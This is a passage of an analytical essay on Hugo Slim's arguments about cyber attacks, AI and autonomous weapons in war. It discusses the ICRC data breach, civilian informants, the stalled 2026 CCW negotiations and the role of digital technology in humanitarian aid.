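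Anonymity has turned out to be less complete than Slim suggested. CERT Polska compared servers, routers and traffic patterns and found a close match with a hacking group that one security company calls Berserk Bear. Investigators have tied Sandworm to the Ukrainian attacks in similar detail. But Slim was worried about commanders, and identifying a group does not identify the person who gave the order. His proposed rule would help only if attackers were willing to admit their attacks, and they usually want to be able to deny involvement in operations below the threshold of war. Even Trump's public boast about Caracas revealed too little for anyone to judge whether a cyber attack had taken place or whether it was lawful.

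### The digital civilian

ELAC's *Civilian experience of war* describes how being a "digital civilian" both helps and endangers people. Phones keep people in touch with family, work and public services, and many now receive aid as cash transfers by phone. They also bring disinformation and hate speech, and an attacker can use a phone's location to find its owner. Armies already do this to each other. The CyberWire relayed a report that Ukraine had killed a Russian general and his staff early in the invasion after intercepting and locating his call. It added that this was far more discriminating than attacking a city, which supports Slim's point about precision as well as his fear.

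ELAC takes its figures on connectivity from a survey called Digital 2021. They give the share of people who use each technology.

| | Mobile phone | Internet | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 66.6% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Yemen | 60.4% | 26.6% | 10.6% |
| Ethiopia | 41% | 19% | 5.5% |

Exposure to digital harm therefore differs greatly between wars, and between kinds of harm within one war. Yemen was close to the world average for mobile phones, so losing a telephone network could hurt people there about as widely as elsewhere. But only about one in ten Yemenis and one in 18 Ethiopians used social media, so a false story posted there would reach most people in those countries second-hand, if at all. Slim's description of civilians living virtual lives fits Ukraine much better than it fitted Ethiopia in 2021.

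People without phones are also exposed through the records that governments and aid agencies keep about civilians. ELAC calls these records "digital bodies", and they may include a villager who has never been online.

### The attack on the Red Cross

Nine days before Slim's book came out, the ICRC learned how vulnerable such records are. According to its account (ICRC 2022), updated that June, hackers entered its servers on 9 November 2021 through a flaw in software that checks users' identities. A patch existed, but the ICRC had not applied it in time. Once inside, the hackers posed as legitimate users and administrators, which let them access the data despite its encryption. They had written code specifically for those servers, and most of their files evaded the anti-malware tools. The ICRC noticed something wrong only after installing more advanced detection software as part of a planned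 upgrade. It established what had happened on 18 January 2022, 70 days after the break-in.

The servers held the names, locations and contact details of more than 515,000 people, including missing people, their relatives and detainees. According to the ICRC's news release of 19 January, *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022), the data came from at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. The data belonged to Restoring Family Links, a programme that was reuniting an average of 12 missing people a day with their families. In the release, the ICRC first said that the hackers had attacked a Swiss company that stored its data, but it later corrected this to say that they had targeted the ICRC's own servers.

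The ICRC took the servers offline. A month later, its director-general, Mardini, wrote in an open letter, *ICRC cyber-attack*, that staff were still tracing people at a minimal level with simple spreadsheets. Red Cross workers phoned or wrote to the people affected, and sometimes travelled to remote communities to inform them. By late June the systems were running again, with two-factor authentication, after outside specialists had tested whether they could break in.

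The hackers deleted nothing, demanded no ransom and never made contact. The ICRC presumed that they had copied the data but knew of no case in which anyone had published or traded it, and it refused to speculate about who they were. ELAC calls the breach "criminal hacking", but the hackers may not have been an ordinary gang. The ICRC said that their tools were of a kind used mainly by advanced groups, which typically belong to states or have their support.

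The breach supports Slim's warnings about personal data and anonymity, though the only harms the ICRC could confirm were the loss of privacy and the disruption of its tracing work. It also shows that a narrow attack can matter, since the hackers affected one programme whose users were people an enemy might want to find.

### Civilians who join in

According to ELAC, billions of people now watch or join in wars online. Millions of them, far from the fighting, take sides by liking and sharing messages. Johais lists more demanding kinds of participation, including hacking, analysing public data for an army and raising money for equipment.

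These activities have different legal consequences. Civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Sari explains that using a phone to direct an assault counts as direct participation, while using it to rant about the enemy or donate money does not. Most of ELAC's "billions" are therefore not direct participants under the law, and Sari rejects the idea that everyone has become a participant.

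The hardest cases are civilians who report what they see. *Digital Connectivity and Digital Informants in War* (McDonald, 2025) explains why they have become so useful. An army can receive a photograph with GPS coordinates almost at once, and it doesn't have to rely on the sender to identify a tank correctly. The ICRC and other humanitarians interpret the rules on when civilians lose protection from attack as narrowly as possible. In the extreme version, soldiers may attack an informant only if the information is directly used in an attack, and only during the second or so it takes to send. McDonald objects that no soldier could time an attack that precisely, so the rule in practice makes informants immune. But a wider reading could expose an enormous number of people to attack, including researchers who work out the position of a military base from public images.

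The narrow reading is still the safer one. A soldier cannot tell whether someone holding up a phone is sending coordinates or calling a sister, so the wider reading would endanger both. Governments have made the confusion worse. Ukraine built tools for reporting Russian forces into its general platform for digital public services, and McDonald warns that such designs make it hard for citizens to stay neutral. In *Civilianization of Digital Operations*, Macak and Vignati (2023) likewise worry about warring parties that draw civilians into military cyber operations and expose them to harm. McDonald does not estimate how often soldiers have attacked civilians for reporting, so the size of the danger remains unknown.

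### What AI changes

AI played little part in the best-documented cyber attacks of these years. The October 2022 power cut and the attack on Poland relied on stolen access, destructive software and prepared scripts, none of which requires AI. The need for preparation limited the attackers. Proska and colleagues estimate that Sandworm may have needed about two months to develop its attack on the substations, which they considered fast. AI that finds flaws and writes code shortens this work, so the narrow effects seen up to 2025 are a poor guide to what a skilled group could do with newer tools.

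AI has added to an already serious disinformation problem. The ICRC wrote in 2019, before convincing text and image generators were widely available, that propaganda and false information on social media had increased violence between communities in some places. Generators make false material easier to produce, but it still has to reach people and persuade them. IHL offers limited help because it does not generally prohibit lying. It does forbid threats whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians, and it bars warring parties from encouraging violations of IHL.

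McDonald expects the uncertainty about informants to matter more as armies build their definitions of a lawful target into AI systems. A programmer would then have to decide in advance whether a woman photographing a tank from her window counts as a civilian.

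## What Slim asks of law and of humanitarian organisations

Slim wants people to stay in charge of the machines and to be held to the law. *Humanitarian challenges of artificial intelligence and cyber as weapons* (2019), his article for Astro Awani, ends by calling law and "human control" the best guides to using AI and cyber weapons responsibly. He promised a second article to explain why and to add some optimism. His lectures and the Oxford project contain much of that explanation, but they are gloomier about the law than his promise suggests.

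### Why more law might not help

ELAC calls today's wars "hyperlegal". It cites the scholar Craig Jones, who describes how international law now pervades battle spaces and how hundreds of military lawyers play an ambivalent part in limiting war. Yet the law has three flaws in practice. Much of it is so dense that only specialists understand it. Enforcement is weak, so warring parties usually have no overwhelming reason to comply. And one side can bend the rules to its advantage, a strategy known as "lawfare". As a result, people keep seeing atrocities even though they are told that war has laws.

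The best reason for someone with these views to ask for more law is in *Practising humanity in changing conflict* (2019), the full text of Slim's Australian lecture. He said that the Geneva Conventions are only "ink and paper" until somebody applies them, and that deciding what is proportionate takes judgement rather than "precise calculation". In his view, good judgement comes from virtue and character. A good commander believes that both humanity and winning are right, and knows that they will sometimes conflict. Slim said it could be "infuriating" to let a dangerous enemy go because a strike would hurt too many civilians.

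This helps to explain why human control matters so much to Slim. If the law works only through the conscience of the person applying it, it stops working when something without a conscience makes the decision. Omand would give a machine numerical weights for military gain and civilian deaths. Slim might object that this cannot work, because he does not think the balance can be reduced to numbers.

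The ICRC argues in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* that combatants must make context-specific judgements when they attack, and that losing control of a weapon prevents them from doing so. Human control in this sense follows from legal duties that combatants already have. The ICRC adds that moral responsibility and human dignity also require people to take part in decisions to use force.

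### The limits the ICRC wants

In a position paper, the ICRC (2022) says it first raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011 and began calling for internationally agreed limits in 2015. Before taking the position in this paper, it left open whether those limits should be binding law, policy standards or shared practices. So during Slim's years as head of policy, the ICRC wanted limits but did not insist on a treaty.

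The limits it proposed concern how predictable the weapon is, what it may target, how long and over what area it may operate, in what situations, and how closely people supervise it. These limits help solve the problem of speed, which is that nobody can review every decision of a machine that works faster than people can think. A commander who sends a drone to attack only radar stations, for half an hour, over an empty stretch of sea, can exercise control without approving each strike by judging beforehand what the drone is likely to hit.

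The ICRC now wants a treaty, and its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) sets out a "two-tier" approach. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use. Slim's imagined system, which learns as it fights, would almost certainly be banned, while navies could keep the guns that shoot down missiles. The Zaporizhzhia drone was searching for fuel canisters, so the ban on targeting people might not have covered it, and a restriction on where such drones may search for targets would have mattered more.

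The proposal avoids some of ELAC's three flaws better than others. A ban on machines that target people is simple enough for any soldier to remember. "Unpredictable" is much harder to define, and the second tier would leave lawyers a lot to interpret. Enforcement would be difficult because autonomy is largely a matter of software. Inspectors can count landmines, but a drone that needs a pilot's approval one day could be reprogrammed to attack without it the next.

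Lawfare would be easy too, since a government could put a person in front of a screen and call the result human control.

This matters for programs such as Lavender, which fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because a person formally approves each strike, however little that person checks. The ICRC's president seems to want a broader principle. In the title of her statement to the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026 (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*), she demands that no "weapon, technology or method of war" put the fighting beyond human control. That wording could cover targeting software, but the demand is not a rule.

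### The negotiations freeze

In his Australian lecture, Slim said that a "hot new arms race" was accompanied by "a negotiations freeze", because several states wanted to get ahead before negotiating. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The CCW works by consensus, so one or a few governments can stop the others. ELAC's statement that states "decided not to pursue a new treaty" in December 2021 obscures this, because it makes the outcome sound like a shared choice.

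The same thing happened at the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the week. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text grew weaker. His publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the result matches the news reports.

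| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
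| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument |

According to Løvold, Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions, and the United States also worked to weaken the text. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states have until 2028 to finish the talks and did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Three months earlier, its president and the UN secretary-general had jointly urged states to begin negotiating at once.

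Slim's diagnosis has held up well. "Freeze" is slightly too strong, because the CCW's expert group has produced a detailed draft that the ICRC considers a robust basis for a treaty. But the leading military powers have not become more willing to be bound by it.

The ICRC's preferred precedent is the CCW protocol that banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread. The comparison is awkward because the ICRC also says that autonomous weapons already exist and are spreading fast. Activists quoted by ABC News think drones that strike independently have appeared only in some conflicts, so there may still be time to prevent the worst of them.

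Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue one outside the CCW. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which the ICRC cites as successes, were negotiated outside it, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could set a standard for everyone else, but it would not bind the countries with the most advanced systems. Slim's alternative was patient diplomacy, though nothing that happened in Geneva suggests that this will be quick. In Australia he said that the ICRC needed especially close relations with all the great powers and should look for common ground with conservative and nationalist governments.

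### An "AI based profession"

In the CHAtroom podcast *New warfare, new humanitarian action* (2022), Slim also said that aid agencies must prepare for "massive casualties and massive displacement" in a big war and ask what it would mean to become "a much more AI based profession". He did not answer that question in the published remarks. ELAC's *Humanitarian aid past and present*, the project's account of the aid system, does not mention AI.

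Solferino 21 contains a historical parallel that may lie behind the idea. During and after the First World War, Herbert Hoover, a mining magnate who later became American president, organised food relief on an industrial scale to match industrial warfare. Computerised war might call for computerised aid in the same way. The parallel is limited, though, because Hoover's ships carried the food that people needed, while software can only help to decide where surgeons and tents should go.

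Slim gave his most practical suggestions in his 2020 interview with the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. He said drones could survey ground littered with unexploded bombs and booby-traps before the ICRC's clearance teams walked onto it. Drones were already moving urgent blood supplies, and he expected them to carry larger loads over bad roads. These are sensible uses, but a soldier may be unable to tell an aid drone from an armed one, particularly in a war where both sides fly thousands of drones.

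He also defended aid by phone against the complaint that agencies had retreated into fortified compounds. The ICRC used phones and social media to ask people what they needed and tell them when services were working again, and circulated photographs to help families find missing relatives. Slim called this "digital proximity" and compared it to the closeness he felt when messaging his children on WhatsApp. But his children already knew him, while a displaced family messaging an agency is writing to strangers who control whether it gets help, and may not know who else can read the message. Slim insisted that the ICRC would always try to reach people in person too.

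Cash has changed aid more than either. ELAC reports that agencies gave 1% of humanitarian aid as cash in 2004 and 18% in 2019. It presents this as a shift to digital money, but Slim noted in the interview that agencies can also hand out cash physically, so the share sent by phone must have been smaller than 18%. Cash lets people decide what to buy, which fits Slim's belief in "humanitarian self-determination". However, money sent by phone becomes unavailable when the network fails.

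Slim expects a big war to spread into cyberspace and outer space, where the networks and satellites are. This is a problem for his whole programme, because an agency that relied on those systems for surveys, messages and payments would be weakest in the war he wants it to prepare for. Ukraine's largest phone operator took about a week to restore service after a cyberattack in December 2023. Agencies would also need stocks of banknotes, paper lists and radios, which would be complicated and expensive.

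### A delegation in cyberspace

The ICRC launched its first "Delegation in Cyber Space" in February 2022, according to ELAC, weeks after it discovered that hackers had been in its servers. An ICRC delegation usually works in one country, where its staff can visit prisons and negotiate with commanders. Cyberspace has no equivalent commander to negotiate with, and the hackers who broke into the ICRC never made contact. Protecting data is the more achievable part of the work because an agency can do it without anyone else's consent.

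ELAC says that "a great part of humanitarian time" is now spent monitoring cyber warfare, guarding data and countering disinformation and hate speech. It gives no figures, and the claim is hard to believe of people who run clinics and repair water pumps. ELAC itself writes that most humanitarians work with communities living through the long aftermath of violence.

### Does digital aid make things simpler?

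Three of Slim's wider reforms bear on technology. He wants simpler aid, with fewer standards and objectives. He wants international agencies to invest in local organisations instead of serving long lists of individuals. He also wants those agencies to accept that the Western aid system will be one of several, alongside Chinese, Indian, African and Russian ones, in a "system of systems".

Digital aid fits badly with the call for simplicity. ELAC lists "digital space and digital money" among the five areas in which aid became more elaborate after 2000, along with widening needs and the growth of long-term welfare. It then asks for simplicity without saying how much of the digital work should be cut. A phone payment looks simple to the person receiving it, but the agency has to register people, check their identities, remove duplicates, sign contracts with phone companies and secure the records.

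The effect on local power depends on who runs the system. ELAC welcomes the Humanitarian Data Exchange, a UN service in The Hague that pools and shares data from across the sector. Shared data gives a local charity some independence, because it can use information it could not afford to collect itself. But if a headquarters in Geneva designs the database and decides who qualifies for help, the charity in effect becomes a local office. Slim said on the podcast that powerful agencies often use neutrality as an excuse for not handing over control. Data protection could easily become a more persuasive excuse, because small organisations often do have weaker security.

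The ICRC breach shows that storing data centrally is not safe either. The hackers reached the records of dozens of national societies through one set of servers. If each society had kept its own records, a single break-in would have exposed fewer people, though some societies would probably have been easier to hack or more vulnerable to pressure from their governments. An agency that collects less information has less that can be stolen or handed over, wherever it keeps its records. This is the best argument for Slim's simpler aid, and he could have made more of it.

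Having several aid systems would make the problem harder. Agencies funded by rival powers would have good reasons to share figures on food and disease, but a list of refugees' names and locations could help the government those refugees had fled. To cooperate, the systems would need strict rules on which data they may share, and ELAC does not discuss any.

Funding cuts have changed the debate since Slim wrote. ELAC describes a boom in which the humanitarian system's annual budget grew from $5.9 billion in 2000 to $30.9 billion in 2021. In 2025 the United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, and other large donors cut their spending too. Cuts force agencies to do less, but not necessarily more simply, and they affect local organisations that depend on the same donors. They also make it tempting to replace staff with software. Slim wanted power and resources to move to local organisations,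 but an automated system run from headquarters would replace some staff without shifting control to those organisations.
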